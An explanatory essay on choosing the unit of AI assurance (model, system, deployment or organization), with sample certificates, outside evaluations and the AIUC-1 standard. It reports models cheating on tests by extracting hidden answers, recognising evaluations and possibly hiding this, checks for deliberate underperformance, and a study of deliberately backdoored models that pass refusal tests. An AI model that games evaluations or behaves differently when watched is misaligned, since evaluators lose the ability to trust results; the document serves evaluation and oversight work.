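# Choosing the unit of assurance for AI: organization, model, system or deployment

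## What assurance is and the four things it can attach to

AI assurance is the practice of giving people good reason to believe a claim about an AI product or the organization behind it. A hospital that buys medical software cannot retrain the model inside it or sit in on the vendor's meetings, so it has to rely on somebody's claims, as do regulators and patients. ISO/IEC/IEEE's vocabulary standard, *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". Those grounds consist of evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Without the argument, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), claims and evidence produce only the appearance of assurance.

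For AI, it is hard to settle what the claim is about. It could be a trained model, the working software around the model, one use of that software in one place, or the company that builds and changes all of these. The question took its present shape in 2023. Until then, AI auditors had mostly examined single applications, such as recruitment tools. That was not enough for large language models, because one company trains the model and many others adapt it. In *Auditing large language models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) proposed three separate audits. A governance audit examines the model provider's procedures, incentives and lines of responsibility. A model audit tests the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it, for qualities such as robustness and truthfulness. An application audit checks that a product built on the model has a lawful purpose that fits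 the model's intended use, and then tracks the product's effects on people. Each audit informs the others. For example, application auditors check whether a product's designers took account of the limits that the model audit found.

Mökander and colleagues wanted all three audits to be done together. But a buyer may have only one certificate and needs to know how much they can conclude from it alone.

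(The words "audit" and "assurance" overlap. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reserve "audit" for judging outcomes, mostly after release, and use "assurance" for work that also covers the process and runs through a product's whole life. On their account an audit is one element of assurance.)

### The five parts of a claim

Suppose a vendor tells a hospital, "Our AI is safe for checking medication." Nobody can test that claim until the vendor names the unit, meaning the exact thing the claim is about, and a property with a limit on it. The vendor also has to state the conditions under which the property holds, how much confidence the evidence supports, and when the claim lapses.

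Most of this comes from engineering. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines a claim as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within limits, with a limit on the uncertainty, for some duration and under stated conditions. The standard assumes that the property belongs to a system. With AI, the unit is the disputed part, so it needs to be stated separately. ISO/IEC (2019), a standard for bodies that verify other people's claims, adds that a claim should be clearly identifiable and that a checker should be able to measure it consistently against specified requirements.

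Checking requires all five parts. If the unit is missing, for example, a tester does not know which file, product or hospital ward to examine, and the vendor can dismiss any bad result by saying it applies to a different version.

If the property is missing, there is nothing to test. The online essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* argues this by comparing language models with metal rods. Engineers rate a rod for a certain load, at certain temperatures, for a certain time. A rod that bends too far under that load fails, so passing the test is informative. Language models had no such rating. Testers tried known ways of making them misbehave, but nobody had written down which behavior, in which use, would count as failure. The essay concludes that calling a model safe is meaningless until somebody does.

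Commenters objected that a rod is just as strong whether or not a standard for rods exists, and that people can sensibly discuss when a grizzly bear is safe without consulting a standard. Another commenter argued that outside testers had tried and failed to get GPT-4 to do dangerous things, which was some evidence of safety. The essay's author accepted that a thing can be safe without anyone knowing it, and narrowed the thesis to say that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect without an idea of what unsafe would mean in that respect. The GPT-4 example fits this narrower thesis, since anyone who tries to provoke dangerous behavior already has some idea of what would count. Assurance requires only the narrower thesis, because it deals in claims.

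Conditions matter for AI as they do for rods, but there are more of them. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI with a physical body, says the main claim should identify the model and system versions, the range of tasks, the tools, the operating domain, the structure of authority and the criteria for acceptable risk. A vendor who leaves out the conditions can blame any failure on unusual use.

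Confidence brings in some arithmetic. Say a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failure. If the true failure rate were *p*, a clean run would have probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still gives a clean run a 5 percent chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), and that is the upper bound on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to put an AI system into use, works out the counts:

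| Trials without a failure | Failure rate, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 29 | below 1 in 10 |
| 299 | below 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | below 1 in 1,000 |

"We found no failures" could describe any row of the table, so the reader also needs to know the number of trials. The bound also assumes that the trials are independent and come from the same mix of cases as real use, so if the conditions are misstated, the stated confidence is unjustified too. Srivastava would have the tester set the tolerable failure rate before the test, and treats the claim as unresolved if the bound is above that rate. Twenty-nine trials without a failure would leave a claim of "below 1 in 100" unresolved. Srivastava also grades evidence by who ran the trials, from self-assessment by the building team up to assessment by an outside party with no commercial stake in the result, but notes that independence does not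 make evidence correct.

The last part, expiry, usually needs a list of events as well as a date. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes what happens to shared research software after its first review: people adapt the models, agents receive new tools, and collaborators enter or leave. The paper treats assurance as something to maintain, so that a reviewer can ask whether a claim held for as long as people depended on it. A claim's validity conditions are the facts that must stay true for it to hold. If a vendor alters a product in March, nobody can say in April whether a claim made in January is true of the product unless someone has specified whether the claim still covers it.

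### Model, scaffold, system, deployment, organization

A model is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training produces, stored in a file. A digital fingerprint computed from the file identifies the model, and changing the weights changes the fingerprint. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, changes the weights and so produces a different model, a derivative of the first.

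A model does nothing until some software calls it. That software, called the scaffold, consists of the prompts, tools, memory and filters, and the loop that passes input to the model and acts on its output. A model together with one specific scaffold is a system. A deployment is a system used by particular people, for a particular purpose, under particular oversight. An organization is the company or other body that produces, changes or operates the other three through its decisions and processes.

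Some sources draw these lines differently. ISO/IEC/IEEE count the personnel who run a system as part of the complete system, Srivastava includes the operating context, and the application audit of Mökander and colleagues covers system and deployment together. Separating system from deployment is useful in practice because a software firm can freeze its scaffold but not a customer's staffing.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the relation into a formula:

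B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behavior people encounter in practice. M stands for the model's weights, S for the scaffold and C for the context of use: who the users are, what the task is and who oversees it. The paper illustrates the role of S by showing one question under four scaffolds, each with the same GPT-4o weights. A person who takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, asks whether a potassium supplement is safe. Under a plain chatbot scaffold, the model warns against starting potassium and briefly explains why. The second scaffold makes it ask about the dose, kidney disease and recent blood tests before it answers. The third makes it propose a plan and wait for approval. The fourth makes it add a confidence level to the answer, the assumptions behind it and ways to verify it. These dialogues are illustrations, not experimental results, but they show why the weights alone cannot determine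 behavior.

The formula also distinguishes the units by which terms a claim fixes. A claim about a model fixes M, a claim about a system fixes M and S, and a claim about a deployment fixes all three. Even a model test involves some scaffold and context, since a tester has to send the model a prompt, so a claim about a model should list that minimal setup among its conditions. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend narrowing a claim such as "model M is aligned" to a score on named dimensions, under a named scaffold, in a named context. This gives the unit, the property and the conditions, but their template has no line for an expiry date, and the formula has no term for time.

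Organizations choose M, S and C and keep changing them after the first assessment, so behavior at time t is B(t) = f(M(t), S(t), C(t)). A claim about an organization is a claim about how it makes those choices. Some conditions are outside its control. A hospital cannot choose which illnesses arrive in winter, for example, but it can decide whether anyone checks that the software still handles them.

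### A medication checker and its certificates

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose language model. A software firm fine-tunes the model on pharmacy notes and gives it access to patient records and a database of drug interactions. A hospital installs the resulting system to check medication orders. The system flags dangerous combinations, and a pharmacist decides what to do about each flagged order. The case involves two models (the developer's original and the firm's derivative), one system, one deployment and three organizations.

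A certificate for the developer's model might read as follows. All the details are invented, and the trial counts follow the table above.

> The model with fingerprint 9f3c complies with fewer than 1 in 100 harmful requests of the kinds in test set T. The tester sent single requests in English, with the developer's standard prompt and no tools. The model complied with none of the 299 requests drawn at random, which gives 95 percent confidence in the stated rate. This certificate expires after twelve months and covers no other file.

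The property is a limit on the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The certificate has an end date because people keep inventing new kinds of harmful request, even though the weights do not age. The last line is more awkward because the firm's fine-tuning produced a new file with a new fingerprint, so this certificate does not cover the model that the hospital runs. Reading it as a promise about the hospital's patients would be an abstraction error, which means mistaking a true finding about one part for a finding about the whole.

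The firm could obtain a certificate for its system:

> Medication checker 4.2 (model 51ab, prompt 12, read-only access to records, interaction database of March 1, output filter 3) misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 severe drug interactions. This claim has 95 percent confidence, based on a test in which the checker flagged all 2,995 orders with a known severe interaction. The test orders came from complete adult records in English. This certificate expires after six months, or when any listed component changes.

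This is much closer to what the hospital wants to know. Still, a checker that flagged every single order would pass the same test, and the pharmacists would soon stop reading the flags. Whether they do is a fact about the deployment:

> On the hospital's adult wards, with checker 4.2 in use and a pharmacist deciding on each flagged order, fewer than 1 in 100 orders with a severe interaction get past both. No pharmacist handles more than 30 flagged orders an hour. The 1 in 100 limit has 95 percent confidence, based on a test in which pharmacists stopped all 299 dummy orders planted during ordinary shifts. This certificate expires after three months, or sooner if the checker, the staffing or the wards change.

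Srivastava requires tests with planted errors at a realistic workload before giving human oversight any credit. Each dummy order takes up a working pharmacist's time, so the limit in this certificate is ten times looser than the one for the system. This weaker limit applies to something closer to the patient, but only at this hospital, so it provides no assurance for a children's hospital across town.

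Finally, an auditor could certify the software firm:

> The firm tests every new version of its medical products against a written standard before release, and informs customers of a serious failure within two working days. This statement covers the medical division, under edition 7 of its procedures. An outside auditor read the test records for all 24 releases of the past year, compared the dates of failure reports and customer notices, and interviewed the staff responsible. This certificate expires after twelve months, or sooner if the firm changes hands or disbands its testing team.

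It contains no failure rate for drug interactions. The auditor's evidence is also largely procedural, and *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes procedural evidence from formal and empirical evidence and advises against merging the three into one score. If we apply the formula for clean trials anyway, 24 releases out of 24 would only put the share of untested releases below about 12 percent, and successive releases by one team are hardly independent trials. However, this is the only one of the four certificates with any bearing on checker 4.3, which the firm has not yet written.

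The developer and the hospital could each hold an organizational certificate too. Mökander and colleagues considered extending governance audits to the companies that build on language models, but judged this difficult because those companies are so numerous and scattered. Their governance audit would therefore examine the developer, but not the firm that changed the weights or the hospital that decides how many pharmacists are on shift.

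## The case for assuring the model

One set of weights usually underlies many commercial products, so a dangerous ability in the weights is a problem for all of them. This is a reason to issue the developer's certificate, even though it looks like the least useful of the four to the hospital in the medication example, because it covers a file that the hospital does not run.

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two are one model with different safeguards in areas such as biology and hacking, and the model also powers a security product for businesses. Anthropic kept this arrangement for the 5.2 versions in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

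Suppose a tester found that this model could design a new biological weapon. The finding would matter for all these products, and a tester who saw only Fable, with its filters on, might have missed it. If Anthropic trained the ability out of the weights and deployed the new file, the repair would reach every product that calls the model, whereas a better filter on Fable would not change Mythos. But the repaired file would have a new fingerprint, so the repair would also invalidate the old certificate.

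Weights are also easier to identify than a system or a deployment. Two people can compare the fingerprints (hashes) of their files, but no such check exists for deployments in two hospital wards. Outside testers often can't make this comparison, because they reach the model through the developer's servers and have to trust the developer about which file is running. They may also be testing an early version. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined two pre-release checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during development) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A fingerprint in the report would let anyone with the released file check whether it is the one tested.

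The case for assuring the model is strongest when anyone can download the weights. While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can add a filter, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, whoever holds a copy decides whether to do any of this. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) points out that an output filter covers the deployment and not the released weights. Only some of the people who download the weights will submit their products to an auditor. The release is therefore the last point at which anyone can be sure of an inspection, and the only thing to inspect at that point is the model.

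### How an outside assessment runs

The research organization METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has published reports on individual models since March 2023. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for this work, but developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It has also tested some models, including DeepSeek-R1, without the developer's involvement. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes outsiders who check a developer's own tests from those who bring their own methods, and gives METR as an example of the second group.

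An assessment begins with access to the model. For METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards (METR, 2026). OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning, sent a guide to setting up its coding scaffold, and answered a questionnaire. Access tends to be brief. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1.

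The next step is testing. One of METR's main measures is the 50 percent time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Testers also use evidence from others. For Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with a member of staff.

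The tester then has to find out whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because it refused, struggled with clumsy tools, or underperformed on purpose. Removing safeguards deals with refusals, which is why OpenAI switched off its biology filter for SecureBio. A guide to the developer's own scaffold helps with the tools. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of it and gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" about whether the results could be misleading. METR concluded that strategic underperformance was unlikely.

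Finally, the developer usually has some power over the report. METR (2026) drafted the report on Claude Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could review and edit it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

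Government testing can be even more opaque. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It later declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, which will make it harder for outsiders to judge what a test result means.

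### Inability and tendency

These assessments can support two kinds of claim. An inability claim has the form "this model cannot do X under any scaffold we tried". Write r(M, S) for the rate at which model M completes task X under scaffold S. The claim is then

r(M, S) < t for every S in the set Σ

where t is a small threshold and Σ is the list of scaffolds that the tester tried. A tendency claim has the form "this model tends not to do X". It is an average over some mix of prompts and scaffolds, and a different mix can move it up or down.

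A model certificate works better with an inability claim, which says that the model can't do something, because the claim carries over to products. If a model cannot break into a network with good tools and no filters, it is unlikely to do so inside a pharmacy product that uses the same weights. Anyone with the weights can also try to refute the claim, and one clear success on a task that nobody thought the model could do would be strong evidence against it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that safety depends on context and so isn't a property of a model. An inability claim avoids much of this objection because it concerns what the model can do and leaves open whether doing it would be harmful.

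Tendencies depend much more on how the tester prompts the model. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on METR's tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the task can affect how often the model cheats. A reported cheating rate is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports the prompts and task wording.

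Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. In an audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found fairly strong signs inside the network, in 43 percent of transcripts, that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know what the audit implies about ordinary use.

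A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognize tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that another outside tester, Apollo Research, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without saying so, since METR saw the same model reason about the evaluation environment.

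Inability claims have their own problems, one of which is that better scaffolds can overturn them. Adding a scaffold to Σ can raise the highest observed success rate but never lower it, so testing four scaffolds doesn't prove that the model would fail with a fifth. In Anthropic's trials of Mythos 5.2 with teams of experts, for example, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the system card, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), attributes some of the teams' operational problems to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability. If so, better software might raise the score without any change to the weights.

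The tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects, but it based this judgment partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

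Scoring rules matter too. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as success is the cautious choice for an inability claim because it gives the highest estimate of what the model can do.

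The more basic problem is that as models become more capable, developers can make fewer claims about what they cannot do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It claimed only, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in hacking and in biology and chemistry. When a model has a dangerous ability, its developer has to rely on refusals, filters and access controls. Refusals are a tendency of the model, while filters and access controls belong to the system or the deployment.

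### Looking inside the weights

Testers might do better on tendencies if they could examine what produces them. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for the place where a model stores the preferences that it learned from people. The study compared two versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B, one before and one after training to follow instructions, on 80 pairs of answers that people had ranked. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly the model favored the answer that people preferred:

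Δ = log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

Chaudhury then copied one layer's activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a text) from the tuned model into the untuned one and measured the change in Δ. Copying raised Δ, mostly in the middle layers. Of the network's layers, numbered 0 to 15, a regression that discards uninformative layers kept only layer 8. At layer 9, copying just four directions in the activations reproduced nearly the full effect.

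If this held generally, an assessor could inspect a model's preferences directly, whatever product used it. But the evidence is thin, because Chaudhury tested only one pair of small models and the write-up is inconsistent. The share of variance attributed to the four directions is about 15 percent in the text but 98.6 percent in a table, and the description of how Meta trained the tuned model differs between the text and a figure. The coefficient for layer 8 is also negative, so larger differences between the two models at that layer went with smaller gains, which is odd if the layer is the source of the gain.

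Jiang and colleagues have stronger evidence for a narrower point, namely that a model can pass behavioral tests and still be very close to harmful behavior. They retrained three small open models to refuse harmful requests as usual, but to comply when somebody adds a fixed vector to the activations at one middle layer:

h ← h + 0.06 ρ d

Here h is the activation, ρ is its typical size, and d is a direction of length one that points from the original model's activations toward those of a model trained to comply. The push is thus about 6 percent of the activation's normal size. Jiang and colleagues then ran the same tests on the original and retrained models. In the table, the original model's result comes first in each cell:

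| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with plain harmful requests | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Compliance after a small push, optimized for each request | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning to reach 80% compliance | 10, 5 | 16.7, 5 | 25, 5 |

The retrained models look at least as safe as the originals when judged by their refusals. A classifier that reads the activations without changing them couldn't tell the two apart either. The difference appeared when the testers changed the activations. Pushing them in random directions by the same amount produced compliance on at most 12 percent of requests, so the weakness lies in particular directions. On Llama, adding an optimized string of text to the prompt also produced compliance more often in the retrained model (52 percent of requests) than in the original (16 percent).

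Jiang and colleagues built these models to have the flaw, and do not claim that ordinary training produces it. They ran the same checks on four released models with safety training and found no large gap, although one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push in the harmful direction and 8 after a random one. Their result still limits what anyone can conclude from refusals. The example certificate for model 9f3c in the medication case rested on 299 refusals, and a model with this flaw might qualify for it as easily as a sound one. The result also gives assessors a reason to ask for the weights, since nobody can run these interventions through an ordinary API like the one METR used for GPT-5.6 Sol.

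### An honest model certificate

The certificate for 9f3c makes a tendency claim. It is honest as long as readers apply it only to the stated kinds of request and the stated prompt. An inability certificate can be useful to more people, but it has to list the scaffolds and the effort behind the tests. It also needs the full 299 attempts under each scaffold to support a limit of 1 in 100, since spreading them across four scaffolds would support only "below 1 in 25" for each. With invented details, the wording could be:

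> Under each of the four scaffolds in list L, the model with fingerprint 9f3c completes fewer than 1 in 100 network break-ins of the kinds in task set N. The tester made 299 attempts per scaffold on tasks drawn at random, allowed ten million tokens for each attempt, and counted cheating as success. None succeeded, which gives 95 percent confidence in the stated rate. The tester had the weights and saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in the model's reasoning. A version that the developer had trained not to refuse, with fingerprint 77b0, also failed every attempt. The developer checked this text for trade secrets and requested no other changes. This certificate does not cover what the model tends to do, other scaffolds, or models derived from this one. It expires after six months, or sooner if a new scaffold raises the model's score on public benchmark K more than a tenth above the best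 score under list L.

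## The case for assuring the system

The software around a model can change what people get from it while the weights stay the same. Vishwarupe and colleagues build their case on two imagined clinical tools that share one model. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, tool A passes the question to the model and returns the first answer. Tool B has a scaffold that makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medications and allergies, and wait for that information before it recommends anything.

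In the notation B = f(M, S, C), the two tools have the same M and the same C, but

f(M, S_A, C) ≠ f(M, S_B, C)

A test of the weights alone evaluates only M, so it must give both tools the same score. Nobody can tell from that score which tool asks about allergies. Statisticians would call whether a tool asks about allergies non-identifiable from this test, because either answer fits the same evidence.

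### How far the argument goes

One pair of scaffolds that make the same model behave differently is enough to prove that the weights alone do not determine behavior, and such pairs are easy to find. This does not make evidence about the weights useless, and Vishwarupe and colleagues do not claim that it does. If a test found that the model often confuses two drugs with similar names, the finding would count against both tools, since neither scaffold addresses that confusion. A model test can rule out many possibilities and still leave open how a particular product behaves.

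The same scaffold can also work differently with different models. With tool B's scaffold, one model might follow the instruction to ask about allergies and another might ignore it. Vishwarupe and colleagues saw something like this in an experiment with 180 transcripts, where an instruction that transformed one model's answers had no measurable effect on another's. Evidence about a scaffold therefore doesn't carry over to a new model either, so a system certificate has to name both the model and the scaffold.

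The paper's rule that evidence at one level gives "only an upper bound" for claims at higher levels seems doubtful. If it means that a system can do no better than its model alone, the clinical example contradicts it, because tool B asks about allergies and the bare model does not.

A developer can also repair a fault through the scaffold. For example, a model may often fail to mention obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. Its developer, which sells a coding agent built on the model, could add an instruction to that agent to report every obstacle. If the instruction works, a certificate for the model would record the fault but not the repair. But a company that calls the same model from its own software doesn't get the instruction, so the model certificate would be the better guide for that company.

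### What existing benchmarks leave out

A buyer might hope that published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, already cover the behavior that scaffolds affect. Vishwarupe and colleagues checked 16 of them against eight dimensions:

- handling of unclear requests
- the user's control over how the model works
- help for the user in checking an answer
- memory for earlier parts of a conversation
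- shared understanding
- who does the work of repairing misunderstandings
- adaptation to the individual user
- realistic workflow and oversight

Two trained coders from outside the author team independently gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on each dimension, and had to back every score above 0 with a quotation from the benchmark's own paper. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. The usual measure of such agreement is Cohen's kappa:

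κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The audit had a kappa of 0.87 and an observed agreement of 94 percent, which implies that the agreement expected by chance was about half. That is unsurprising when most scores are 0.

None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether users get help checking an answer. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools and follow a company's policies, earned any credit for the user's control over the process, and it earned 1 point. Realistic data also did not guarantee realistic scoring. WildBench takes its tasks from a pool of more than a million real conversations but scores only a single response to each task.

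The audit examined benchmarks, not models, so a model may well help its users check answers even though no benchmark gives credit for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues took the audit's dimensions from research on how people interact with computers, and concede that dimensions drawn from another field would produce a different audit. Only HELM, a large suite of language model tests, came close to earning credit for helping users check answers. One coder wanted to give it partial credit for its measures of explanation, but the final score was 0 because those measures serve researchers rather than users.

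The reason to test the product itself comes from the identical-weights argument, not from this gap in the benchmarks. The audit shows that buyers can't look up help with checking in the benchmarks it covered. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that an existing benchmark such as MT-Bench could add a score for it, but that score would still measure the property only under the benchmark's own prompts.

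### Alignment profiles

Vishwarupe and colleagues would replace the single alignment score with an "alignment profile", a form with six fields. The medication checker from the earlier example, whose certificate promised that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 severe interactions, might have this profile:

| Field | Entry for medication checker 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Level of the claim | Response: one order goes in, and a flag or no flag comes out |
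| Evidence about the model | Fine-tuned on pharmacy notes; no separate test of the weights |
| Evidence about interaction | Not measured on any of the eight dimensions |
| Scaffold | Prompt 12, read-only access to records, interaction database of March 1, output filter 3, all held fixed |
| Context | Complete adult records in English; no pharmacist took part |
| Scope of the claim | This model under this scaffold, for orders of this kind |

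The third row shows a gap in the certificate. The checker may flag nearly every dangerous order without giving the pharmacist any reason to believe the flags, and a pharmacist who cannot check a flag may override it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that a vendor could write "not measured" in every row, but reply that if the vendor still makes a broad claim, any reviewer can see that the form is inconsistent. They intend the profile as a way of wording claims, not as a certification scheme, so it has no pass mark. A hospital that wants a yes or no would still have to set a limit for each row it cares about.

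### The parts list

One fingerprint identifies a model, but a system needs a list of parts. A long one appears in AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which certifies AI agents, meaning AI software that chooses and carries out actions with some independence. Its list includes:

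- the models and their versions
- prompts, policies and guardrails
- the sources from which the system retrieves information
- memory and any other state that persists
- tools and connected systems
- credentials, permissions and limits on spending or volume
- other agents to which the system can delegate
- the points at which a person must approve an action
- monitoring, and the means of stopping the system
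- the environment in which it runs

Permissions belong on the list because an agent that can refund at most $50 poses a different risk from one with the same tool and no limit. The customer may decide some of the other entries, such as who approves an action, so a vendor can't always complete the list alone.

A tester can fingerprint every part that is a file. But the model may run on its developer's servers, a database may update overnight, and a web search may return different pages tomorrow. For these parts, the list can include only a version number or a supplier's promise to announce changes.

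Memory is harder still. Suppose an agent keeps notes from one task and reads them before the next. Write m_k for its memory at the start of task k, x_k for the input and y_k for the output. Then

m_(k+1) = g(m_k, x_k, y_k)

where g is the rule for updating the notes. By the thousandth task, the memory can depend on all 999 earlier ones, and no tester has seen it. If the medication checker had such a memory, pharmacists on one ward might dismiss ten potassium warnings in a row, for good reasons in each case. The checker might note that this ward does not want potassium warnings, and stay silent on the eleventh order, where the warning mattered. Nobody edited anything, and the version number would still be 4.2.

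Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, argues that once an agent carries its state and drives from task to task, alignment becomes a property of the continuing system rather than of a single response or run. A toy experiment in the paper illustrates a dilemma for testers. Tiny controllers with twenty parameters steer a simulated body around a dish. A controller lasts longer near food, and when it expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body. After the controllers had learned to find food, Shkolnikov swapped left and right in the food sensor. A frozen controller, which a certificate could still describe, then steered away from the food, while a population that was still adapting learned the new meaning of the signal. Shkolnikov notes that the experiment does not test persistence across tasks. It also involves no language model, so the argument about real agents rests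 on reasoning alone.

The simplest way to keep a certificate accurate is to clear the system's memory after every task, but the system then loses the benefits of that memory. A vendor who wants to keep the memory could have the tester start each trial from a memory sampled from real use, and add some memories that an attacker has tampered with. The certificate would then cover a range of memories instead of an empty one, and would need a limit on how far the memory may grow beyond that range.

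### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is a commercial example of system assurance. According to AIUC, the standard applies to identified agentic systems. AIUC-accredited auditors examine the vendor's controls, and AIUC runs the technical tests and then decides whether to grant the certificate.

The release of July 2026 has 51 requirements. Six of them call for outside testing at least every three months, covering:

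- resistance to attacks, such as text that tricks the agent into ignoring its instructions
- harmful outputs
- outputs outside the agent's intended scope
- further risks specific to the customer
- made-up information
- misuse of tools

AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorized refund. The vendor first shows that it has restricted the agent to approved tools, capped its transactions and kept records of its tool calls. A tester then tries to get the agent to take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its job. The report records the findings, the repairs and the results of a second test.

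Most of the other requirements concern safeguards and company procedures, such as plans for responding to a failure. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role in the scheme as auditing the organization's governance, policies and processes. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore partly a claim about the vendor. It also relies on evidence about the model. For misuse in hacking or in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the main evidence the standard calls for is the model developer's own test results. This division of labor is sensible because a dangerous ability in the weights concerns every product built on the model, but any weakness in those tests also weakens the certificate.

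The volume of testing can be large. Limebear, who works for ElevenLabs, reports in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that the company's voice agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category. If an agent passed 417 independent trials without a failure, we could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below about 1 in 140. However, Limebear gives no pass rates, and attacks that a tester designs are not a random sample of what customers do, so the figure can't support a claim about failures in ordinary use.

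An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the vendor has the technical tests done at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary page by Fin, which sells customer service agents. The standard also requires the vendor to decide which changes to its product need formal approval, name a person to approve them, and run internal tests before release. Its examples of such changes include a new model, a material change to the main prompt, and a shift of 10 percent in test performance. But none of the 51 requirements makes the certificate lapse when the vendor changes the model or the prompt. A vendor that ships a new version every week could meet the testing schedule by having roughly one version in thirteen tested externally.

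AIUC makes a stricter recommendation to the Financial Stability Board, that banks reassess a system after any material change. It counts changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions and memory, among others, as material. AIUC generally prefers to retest only what the change affects, provided that someone can show the rest is unaffected. That may be easy for a new spending limit, but it is much harder for a new prompt, which can alter every answer the model gives.

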